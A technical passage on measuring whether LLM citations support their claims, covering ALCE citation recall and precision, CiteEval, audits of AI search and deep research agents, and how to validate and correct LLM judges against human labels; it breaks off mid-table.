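When a claim needs more than one source, models often leave one out. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, use the example of a question that asks for the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document is right, but a reader can't confirm the answer from the citation. They call this a citation failure. They call it a response failure when no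 combination of the documents supports the answer, in which case no citation could fix it.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested ten open-weight models on questions that each came with about 20 documents, and they knew which of these held the evidence. They looked separately at the questions each model answered correctly. When one document was enough, models with at least 3 billion parameters cited the right one more than 95% of the time. On questions that needed a chain of two to four facts, the best model, Qwen3-14B, cited 75.6% of the necessary documents. Models usually cited the document that contained the answer and missed those earlier in the chain. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better, but an evaluator should still include some questions that need a chain of facts.

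### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned these rules into two scores that many later studies use. Their benchmark, ALCE, normally treats each sentence as one statement. Let *s* be a statement and *C* the set of passages it cites. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the text *P* entails *s*, and 0 if it does not. For each statement,

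recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0.

Citation recall is the average over all statements, so an uncited statement counts as a failure. Citation precision looks at each citation *c* in turn. The citation is irrelevant if

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the rest of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1.

In words, the citation can't support the statement by itself, and the other citations support it without help. Then

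precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0.

Citation precision is the average score over all citations. The rule does not require the shortest possible list of sources. Gao and colleagues point out that writers often cite several sources for an important claim, and that readers may welcome this.

The table applies the formulas to the statement "Revenue rose from $11.8 million in 2023 to $12.4 million in 2024", using a few invented records besides r7.

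| Sources cited | Recall | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| r7 | 1 | 1 of 1 | It contains both figures |
| r7 and a copy of r7 | 1 | 2 of 2 | Each is enough alone |
| r7 and a staffing record | 1 | 1 of 2 | The staffing record adds nothing |
| A 2023 record and a 2024 record | 1 | 2 of 2 | The statement needs both |
| r7 and a 2023 record | 1 | 1 of 2 | The 2023 record is correct, but r7 is enough |
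| Two 2023 records and a 2024 record | 1 | 1 of 3 | Either 2023 record could go, so both count as irrelevant |
| A 2023 record | 0 | 0 of 1 | The 2024 figure has no source |

The second-last row is odd, because removing both "irrelevant" records would leave the 2023 figure without a source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. Liu, Zhang and Liang's formula handles this case better:

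citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that partially support it, counted only where the citations together support the whole statement and none does so alone. All three records in that row would get credit, but the extra 2023 record next to r7 still would not. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) changes the precision rule so that it no longer penalises comprehensive citation.

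A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. A developer can also inflate the scores less obviously, by using the automatic judge to choose the answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points (from 75.3 to 83.9), but human annotators' scores rose by only 4.6 (from 74.7 to 79.3). Evaluators should therefore score the final answers with a different judge from the one used to select them.

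### Scoring the revenue sentence

ALCE treats the revenue narration as one statement with one citation. Record r7 does not entail the whole sentence, so citation recall is 0 of 1. Precision is also 0 of 1, because ALCE counts a citation as precise only when its statement is fully supported.

r7 supports three of the four claims, so both claim-level scores are 75%. The sentence-level score also depends on how the model divides the claims into sentences. If it had put the cause in a separate sentence with its own citation of r7, recall would have been 1 of 2, or 50%, for the same information.

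The sentence score is still useful because it shows how often a reader can rely on everything in a cited sentence. Once the judge has checked the claims, publishing both scores takes little extra work. An evaluator who publishes only one should state whether it counts sentences or claims.

### The cited source or all the evidence

ALCE's judge reads only the sources that a statement cites. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that the judge should also read the other retrieved sources, the question and the rest of the answer.

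Suppose the system had also retrieved a sales memo that attributes the rise to demand in Asia, but the narration still cited only r7. A judge that reads only r7 would reject the claim and couldn't detect that the memo supports it. Checking whether any retrieved source supports the claim would find the memo but miss the wrong citation, so the evaluator needs both checks.

| Does the cited source support the claim? | Does the other evidence support it? | Finding |
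|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Correct citation |
| Yes | Yes | Correct citation, but another source may be better |
| No | Yes | Wrong citation |
| No | No | Fabrication, unless the sources support it only in combination |

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) covers systems in which several agents do research and another writes the report. Its annotation guidelines require each sentence to be both faithful to the material the writing agent received and correctly cited. Each research note has its own numbered references, so the writing agent can copy a fact correctly but attach a number that belongs to a different note.

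Reading the uncited sources also lets a judge check whether a better one could have been cited. In CiteEval's example, an answer about inertia cites a science fiction film script when a physics book is available. The script supports the statement, so the citation passes a test of support. Conversely, a strict test gives no credit to a citation that supports only part of a statement, even when no better source exists and a reader would rather have that citation than none.

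Xu, Qi and colleagues had annotators review 1,200 answers from four models. The annotators decided where each statement came from, suggested changes to its citations, and rated them from 1 to 5. They kept the existing citation in 67.8% of their editing decisions, added missing evidence in 11.3%, removed a misleading citation in 6.9%, and added a more credible source in 6.7%. A judge that saw only the cited sources could not have suggested the additions.

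CiteEval's automatic version had a correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings of statements, compared with 0.409 for a version of ALCE's recall. Part of the improvement comes from using a stronger judge, because a simpler support measure that also used GPT-4o reached 0.607. The human annotators also followed CiteEval's guidelines, which gives a metric built on the same guidelines an advantage.

CiteEval can leave fabrications out of its score. It marks a statement as "not applicable" if it comes entirely from the model's memory, because no retrieved source could support it. One of its examples is the molecular formula of phenol in an answer whose sources give only the molar mass. Under this rule, "Demand in Asia drove the rise" could also be excluded if it were a separate sentence. An evaluator looking for fabrications should count such statements separately and check whether the answer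 presents them as coming from the records.

### Support as a matter of degree

A yes-or-no verdict treats a dropped qualifier and an invented claim as the same failure. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, instead used a scale from 5, for a sentence the source fully supports, to 1, for a fabricated one. The levels in between are for distortions of something the source contains. Scores of 1 and 2 count as failures.

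The invented examples below show several distortions, not the exact levels of the scale. Suppose r7 called the 2024 figure provisional.

| Sentence citing r7 | Relation to r7 |
|---|---|
| Revenue was a provisional $12.4 million in 2024. | Full support |
| Revenue was $12.4 million in 2024. | The qualifier is missing |
| The new strategy is working, with revenue at a provisional $12.4 million. | The figure is real, but the context changes its meaning |
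| Revenue fell to a provisional $12.4 million in 2024. | The direction is reversed |
| Demand in Asia drove growth in 2024. | Nothing in r7 corresponds to the claim |

Seo and colleagues took 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. Ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, answered all 11,200 questions. The researchers could assess 761,495 pairs of a sentence and a source it cited, and they used GPT-4o-mini to score each pair.

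Overall, 30.6% of the pairs received a failing score of 1 or 2, with rates ranging from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. Most pairs were at one end of the scale or the other, so a yes-or-no test would probably have sorted most of them the same way. The finer scale is more useful for examining individual failures, because a missing qualifier and an invented fact need different corrections.

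The researchers separately rated whether each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. 27.1% of the citations failed this test, and the models' rankings were partly the reverse of their rankings on support. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42.3% of its citations failed on support. The Claude Haiku model failed on support least often, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable.

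Seo and colleagues call all these rates lower bounds, since the pages they couldn't download were mostly forums and question sites, which are often unsuitable sources. That reasoning holds for suitability but less clearly for support, because a model can quote a forum accurately. The judge also compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a source that supplied half of a two-source claim may have received a low score, which would raise the failure rate.

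### High support from the wrong sources

An answer can have accurate citations and still cite the wrong sources for the question. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured this with a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each based on a recent paper about machine learning or language technology. Chaganti treated each paper's reference list as the correct sources for its question. The lists had 17.7 usable entries on average.

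The study uses three measures:

support = supported claims / cited claims

citation recall = correct sources cited / all correct sources

trustworthy coverage = support × citation recall

Chaganti's citation recall measures how many of the correct sources appear in the brief, whereas ALCE's measures how many statements have full support.

The model wrote from papers retrieved by a search in half of the runs and was given the correct papers directly in the other half. Chaganti also varied how many characters of each paper the model could read.

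| Papers supplied | Characters per paper | Support | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Correct | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Correct | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

At 1,500 characters, support was almost identical whether or not the model had the correct papers. Trustworthy coverage, however, was about a third lower with the retrieved papers, because the search had missed more than half of the correct ones. An evaluator who measured only support would wrongly conclude that the search was working as well as it could. Showing the model more text helped it support its claims but couldn't make up for the missing papers.

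Chaganti also tried repairing shorter model-written briefs by deleting, rewriting or re-citing weak claims. All three methods raised support but reduced the number of correct sources cited, so none raised trustworthy coverage above that of an ordinary draft.

The evaluator should publish support and recall alongside their product, because different problems can produce the same result. A product of 0.2 could come from support of 0.8 and recall of 0.25, or the reverse. A reference list is also an imperfect standard, because another paper might answer the question equally well. The support score covers only cited text. With retrieved papers and 1,500 characters, 53.8% of sentences had no citation, and ALCE's recall would have counted them as failures.

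### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Gao and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare citing sources while writing with adding citations afterwards. When the model wrote from five retrieved passages and cited them as it went, citation recall on one dataset was 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the closest passage to each sentence, recall was 26.7%. Correctness scores were similar, at 40.4 and 38.3 respectively. The text written from memory was often right but did not resemble any passage closely enough for the program to match it.

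In that test, the model that added citations afterwards also wrote without the passages, so two things changed at once. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, got a different result from a broader set of methods, most of them using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Human assessors judged every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations written alongside the text. One of their methods for citing afterwards searched for evidence repeatedly and checked each citation, which is much more thorough than attaching the closest passage.

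The automatic scores varied by dataset. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but covered only 27% of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74%. A citation counted as correct only if it matched a list of expected sources, so a different source that supported the claim would have counted as an error.

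These results don't show that one order is always better for support. How the system finds and checks a source probably matters more. The evaluator can apply the same support test to both kinds of system, but a citation that passes may still be a post-rationalization, and detecting that requires a different test.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

In an early audit of commercial systems, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. Human annotators found that, on average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

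Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggest this is because some systems copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but often brought in irrelevant text. Asking users whether an answer is helpful is therefore a poor substitute for checking its sources. The percentages are now out of date because the services have changed so much since.

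### Google AI Overviews in 2026

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) audited the summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and 7,583 of those searches produced an overview.

Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the overviews into 98,020 claims. The same model then compared each claim with the text of every page cited anywhere in its overview and chose one of five labels.

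| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The support is broader or less specific | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims. In one "incorrect" claim, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described it as looping around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. An "omitted" claim named AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned this. In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim had at least vague support.

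Two annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each label. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the judge's on 98. In the other two, the judge overstated how well the source supported the claim. The annotators also found that the extraction step missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews. The judge did not check those facts, so some overviews that appear fully supported may contain unsupported ones.

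The researchers regard 11% as an upper limit, according to the university's announcement of the study (WashU, 2026). They did not collect the content of social media and video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could count as omitted. If the uncollected pages supported every such failed claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages and school closing notices had also changed by the time the researchers collected them. In the climate category, which contained many weather searches, only 48.2% of claims appeared to have support.

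Other choices make the rate lower than it would be under a stricter test. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the overview attached a different page to that claim. The 11% also leaves out claims whose support was labelled "vague". One of these gave the end time of the 2026 Oscars, but the only page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Rejecting all the "vague" claims would raise the rate to 15.4%, so 11% is an upper limit only under the researchers' definition of support. The searches were also unusual, because they were all on trending topics and about half were about sport.

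Few readers are likely to notice an unsupported claim. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that 900 people in the United States, tracked for a month, clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

### Deep research agents

Deep research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on such reports, using 130 research questions. They used a program to collect the citations and checked whether each link worked. Judge models assessed whether the linked page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the facts in that sentence.

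| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share that supported the facts ranged from 38.9% to 76.8%. Onweller and colleagues call this share "factual accuracy", but it measures agreement with the cited page.

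More searching lowered the support rate. GPT-5.4's rate was 79% with at most 2 tool calls, such as searches, and 17% with up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% in both cases. The researchers think that models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

The scoring rules may account for some of the failures. When several uncited sentences came before a citation, the program assigned the citation to all of them. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the others would fail. The judge also read one page at a time, so a sentence combining two sources could fail against each of them. Such failures are probably more common in reports based on many searches. To calibrate the judge, the researchers checked 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, which is a small number for so many pages.

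*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reports much higher citation accuracies for similar products, with 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, as cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, but the models and judges were different, so the gap doesn't mean that citations got worse.

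### Why the published rates differ

The four audits also ask different questions, as the revenue sentence shows.

| Systems audited | What the judge compares | Published support | Revenue sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines, 2023 | A sentence with all the pages it cites | 51.5% | 0 of 1 |
| Ten models with search | A sentence with one cited page | 69.4% score 3 or higher | One score from 1 to 5 |
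| Google AI Overviews | A claim with every page cited in the answer | 89.0% | 3 of 4 |
| Deep research agents | A sentence with one cited page | 38.9% to 76.8% for proprietary models | 0 of 1 |

The AI Overviews audit has the highest rate and also the most lenient rule, since it checks small claims against many pages. That rule must account for some of its lead, though nobody has rescored the same answers under all four rules to find out how much. An evaluator comparing two systems should therefore run both through the same procedure instead of taking their rates from separate studies.

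## Testing the judge against human labels

The support rates in the last section depend on the judge as well as the system. If a judge wrongly rejects one supported claim in twenty, a system that never fabricates will appear to fabricate 5% of its claims. The evaluator therefore needs to measure how often the judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human labels.

### Collecting the labels

1. Run the judge on every claim, then draw a stratified sample, which means sampling at random within separate groups. The two basic groups are the claims the judge flagged as unsupported and the claims it passed. Causes and comparisons may need groups of their own if they are rare.
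2. Give each claim to at least three people, with the same evidence and the same rules for support that the judge had. Hide the judge's verdict.
3. Measure how often the people agree before they discuss anything.
4. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance, such as a majority vote, and report how many there were.

Human annotators and the judge need to see the same evidence, because a difference in what they read can look like a mistake by the judge. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5 and found that 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen a whole web page while the model had only an extract.

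Simple percentage agreement can hide serious disagreement when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose two people each label 100 claims, each marks four as unsupported, and they have two of those in common. They agree on 96 claims out of 100. A common alternative is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

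Chance agreement here is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, so kappa is only 0.48. Kappa can be low simply because one label is so common, though, so the evaluator should also report agreement on the unsupported label alone:

specific agreement = 2 × (claims both mark) / (claims the first marks + claims the second marks)

This gives 4/8, or 50%. If people can't agree on which claims are unsupported, the rules for support probably need work, and validating a judge has to wait until they are fixed. Gupta's raters agreed on only about three quarters of the credit card claims.

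### Sensitivity and specificity

The comparison with human labels produces two numbers:

sensitivity = unsupported claims the judge flags / all unsupported claims

specificity = supported claims the judge passes / all supported claims

Some papers treat "supported" as the positive result, which swaps the two names, so the definitions need checking before anyone copies the figures.

Results from a stratified sample also need weighting. In this invented example, a judge flags 800 of 10,000 claims, and people label 200 flagged claims and 200 unflagged ones.

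| Group | Labelled unsupported | Labelled supported | Claims each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (800) | 80 | 120 | 4 |
| Passed (9,200) | 2 | 198 | 46 |

With weights, sensitivity is 320/412, or 78%, and specificity is 9,108/9,588, or 95%. Without weights, sensitivity would be 80/82, or 98%, and specificity 198/318, or 62%, both badly wrong because the sample contains far too many flagged claims.

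The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the two unsupported claims that people found among the 200 the judge passed. It would have been 87% if they had found one and 63% if they had found four. Labelling more passed claims is tedious because nearly all of them are supported, but it is the only way to find the unsupported claims that the judge misses.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for sensitivity and specificity. If 4% of claims are unsupported, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has an accuracy of 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.95, or 94.4%. A program that passes every claim would score 96%.

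### Correcting the flag rate

The weighted sample already gives an unsupported rate of 412/10,000, or about 4.1%, for those claims. A formula becomes useful when the evaluator runs the same judge on a new, unlabelled batch.

Let *r* be the share of claims the judge flags, *u* the true share that are unsupported, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Flags come from unsupported claims that the judge catches and supported claims that it wrongly rejects:

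*r* = *s* × *u* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *u*)

Solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the new batch, with *s* = 0.80 and *c* = 0.95. Then

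*u* = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

The corrected rate is 4%, half the rate the judge reported. In a batch of 10,000 claims, 400 would be unsupported, and the judge would catch 320 of them. It would also flag 480 of the 9,600 supported claims. Only 40% of its 800 flags would be right, so the evaluator shouldn't publish the flagged claims as fabrications.

This judge overestimates the rate of unsupported claims when the true rate is below 20% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. At 20%, its two kinds of error cancel out. If 40% of claims were unsupported, it would flag 35%. The measured difference between good and bad systems is therefore a quarter smaller than the true difference.

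### When the error rates are slightly wrong

The table keeps the flag rate at 8% and changes the judge's true sensitivity or specificity.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 4.6% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 5.3% | 53% |
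| 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.5% | 65% |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | −1.4% | Impossible |

A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the result by about half a point, whereas a one-point error in specificity changes it by about 1.3 points. Specificity matters more because nearly all the claims are supported, so a small change in the false alarm rate adds or removes many flags. A negative result, as in the last row, means at least one of the inputs is wrong for this batch, perhaps only because of sampling error.

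The formula is also unreliable for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is small. The denominator shrinks as a judge's performance approaches random guessing, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists doing better than random guessing as a condition for using the formula.

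Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Let *n* be the size of the new batch, and let *m*ᵤ and *m*ₛ be the numbers of unsupported and supported claims that people labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *u*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*ᵤ + (1 − *u*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*ₛ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

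With 100 labelled claims of each kind and a very large batch, the 4% estimate has a margin of about 5.5 points either way, so the true value could be zero. Labelling 1,000 supported claims instead of 100 cuts the margin to about 1.8 points, whereas labelling 1,000 unsupported claims instead leaves it close to 5.5.

Sometimes human labels alone give a more precise estimate than a corrected judge. If people labelled 1,100 randomly chosen claims from the new batch and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points, smaller than that of the corrected estimate from the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that human labels alone would have been more precise in all seven cases. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge gave the more precise estimate.

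A judge can still save work if the evaluator reuses one set of labels for many batches. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of unsupported claims changes from batch to batch, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Several studies suggest that sensitivity and specificity often change too.

### AttributionBench and the problem of partial support

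Li and colleagues built AttributionBench from seven existing datasets and reduced each label to supported or not supported. They trained models on four of the datasets and tested them on new examples from those four and on the other three. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% on the new examples from the four training datasets and 81.9% on the other three, measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels. The models are now old, but the figure of about 80% still appears in discussions of how hard the task is.

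That figure doesn't transfer to an ordinary set of answers, because half the claims in each test set were unsupported. If only 4% of claims were unsupported, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would flag 22.4% of all claims, and only one in seven of the flagged claims would be unsupported.

The averages also hide a bias towards accepting claims. When GPT-4 gave a verdict without reasoning first, it accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims in ExpertQA, a dataset of questions written by specialists, but rejected only 16% of the supported ones. Over 66% of the GPT-3.5 errors that Li and colleagues examined came from missing a detail, such as a number or an event, or from failing to draw a simple inference from the source.

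Partly supported statements are especially hard for automatic metrics to score. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven metrics on 12,681 human judgments from the 2023 audit of search engines. It used AUROC, the probability that a metric gives the better-supported of two statements the higher score, where chance is 0.5. AutoAIS was best at classification, scoring 0.93 at separating full support from none, 0.82 for full from partial support, and 0.74 for partial support from none. But a measure of text similarity was better than AutoAIS at ranking possible sources.

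The source supports only part of the revenue sentence, which is another reason to split it into claims. The evaluator should test the judge on the same unit the judge will score, whether that is a claim or a whole sentence.

### The transfer audit

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* tested whether a metric that works on one dataset can be trusted on another. It covers eight automatic scorers, from simple word overlap to models trained to check claims, and separates three properties that people often treat as the same thing:

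- **Provenance:** whether the scorer can pick out the passage an answer came from. The datasets were ASQA, MS MARCO and HotpotQA.
- **Support for generated answers:** whether it agrees with people about support for a sentence that a model wrote. The datasets were four from AttributionBench, plus HAGRID.
- **Support for short edited claims:** whether it notices small changes that make a claim false. The dataset was VitaminC.

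A scorer can be good at finding the right passage but poor at judging whether a passage supports a claim, or the reverse. On ASQA, where the right passages were mixed with distractors that shared many of the same words, a measure of similarity in meaning ranked a right passage first 93% of the time, compared with 59% for an entailment classifier. On VitaminC, the best entailment classifier did better, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with about 0.6 for similarity measures. "Revenue fell to $12.4 million" closely resembles the text of r7, so a similarity measure may well approve it even though r7 reports a rise.

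The rankings also changed between datasets that measure the same property. The table gives AUROC for Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge and for three of the automatic scorers: an entailment classifier trained on general sentence pairs; BERTScore, which measures similarity; and MiniCheck, a small model built to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Entailment classifier | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
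|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 | 0.918 |
| LFQA, long answers | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Stanford-GenSearch, search engines | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| ExpertQA, specialist questions | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 | 0.731 |
| HAGRID, long answers | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.791 | Not tested |

The entailment classifier was the best automatic scorer on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. The eight scorers ranked in roughly opposite order on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Long evidence may explain the classifier's poor result on LFQA, where passages are about 320 words, since it did well on HAGRID, where the evidence is short quotations. The HAGRID result also means that long answers alone don't explain the difference. The researchers could not separate the effect of evidence length from other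 differences between the datasets.

They also chose a scorer by its average on three datasets and used it on the fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.172 below that of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. Always using MiniCheck reduced the gap to 0.044, but MiniCheck was picked with all four results already known. A repeat on eight other datasets also produced different winners. They did not test whether changing the scorer would change the ranking of complete question-answering systems, but their results are a good reason not to choose a judge by its published average.

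### What current judges add

The prompted Claude judge avoided the collapse on LFQA and did much better than the automatic scorers on ExpertQA. It cost about 100 times as much and was not the best on every dataset. It returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 claims in its sample, and giving those claims a neutral score lowered its results by 0.02 to 0.03. Reading only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence may also have lowered its results.

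In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 claims. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Their accuracy was 93% and 88% on AttributedQA, but 58% and 63% on ExpertQA.

Some of those human labels may be wrong, especially where annotators had seen more of the source than the models had. Newer models may also do better. The evaluator still has to label some of the actual claims to check whether the models are right, because two models can agree strongly and both be wrong.

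### Disagreement between judges

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same cited scientific answers to five judges. The share of citations rated as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the judge.

They looked more closely at three of the judges on 300 cited sentences. The published percentages imply these counts:

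| Judge | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|
| AttrScore, a small model trained on citation support | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 20 |
| DeBERTa, an entailment classifier | 53 |

AttrScore and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92% of the sentences, but they flagged only five of the same sentences. Their specific agreement on unsupported citations was 30%, and no other pair had a higher rate.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the judges' different thresholds for accepting a claim as supported. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, all three judges scored supported claims above unsupported ones about equally well. But AttrScore caught 54% of the unsupported claims and passed 90% of the supported ones, while DeBERTa caught 97% and passed only 25%.

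Goo and colleagues conclude that many of the stricter judges' flags are false alarms. They are probably right, but the SciFact error rates can't be used to estimate how many. DeBERTa rejected 75% of supported claims on SciFact but flagged only 18% of all sentences in the scientific answers. Putting its SciFact error rates into the correction formula gives a rate below zero, as it does for the other two judges. The judges must have behaved differently on the scientific answers, so the evaluator needs error rates measured on those answers.

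A vote among the judges wouldn't solve this. The counts imply that a majority vote would flag between 5% and 8% of the sentences, but Goo and colleagues argue that combining several arbitrary thresholds only produces another arbitrary one, and that nothing in the vote shows which threshold is right. Judges can also make the same mistakes. On Stanford-GenSearch, Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.90) but often differed from the human labels. A vote may still reduce random errors, but an evaluator who uses one must measure the panel's sensitivity and specificity, as with any other judge.

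### Setting the threshold from labelled claims

Many judges give a score, and the evaluator chooses the level below which to flag a citation. Goo and colleagues set that level from citations that are known to be unsupported:

1. Sort the judge's scores for *n* such citations from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the share to catch, 1 − *α*.
3. Take the score at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and flag every new citation at or below it.

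With 25 citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 24. On average, the rule catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided they resemble the 25 used to set it.

Unsupported examples usually won't resemble real errors if the evaluator creates them artificially. Goo and colleagues made theirs by pairing answers with other passages from the same paper, which were easy to reject. A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims caught only 37% of the 71 in SciFact, where the evidence was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. Raising the threshold to catch 90% of those would have meant flagging about 46% of the citations in the scientific answers.

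SciFact is deliberately hard, and real errors probably fall in between. But the same problem affects any estimate of sensitivity. If an evaluator tests a judge by attaching a staffing record to a revenue claim, the judge will look much better at finding fabrications than it is.

### Known biases

Researchers have found that model judges may favour text they wrote themselves, respond to irrelevant features such as length, or give different verdicts when run again. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict, as when GPT-4o preferred whichever credit card explanation came first.

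Using a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the answers reduces the risk of self-preference. Running the judge twice shows how often its verdict changes. Calculating specificity on the labelled sample separately for short and long claims, or for each system under comparison, shows whether the judge treats them differently. If it rejects 5% of one system's supported claims and 8% of another's, applying the same correction to both would make the second system look worse than it is.

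A similar error occurs when the judge sees only the beginning of a passage. Goo and colleagues warn that this can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported citations, because the support may come later in the passage.

### Two accuracy scores for the same narratives

A judge's score and a program's score can differ without either being wrong. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model explain how a stock prediction system's reliance on different inputs had changed over six months. Each explanation included both prose and structured claims. They compared two versions of the prompt on the same 400 cases, and one version added information about similar past periods.

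| Measure | What it reads | Without past periods | With past periods |
|---|---|---|---|
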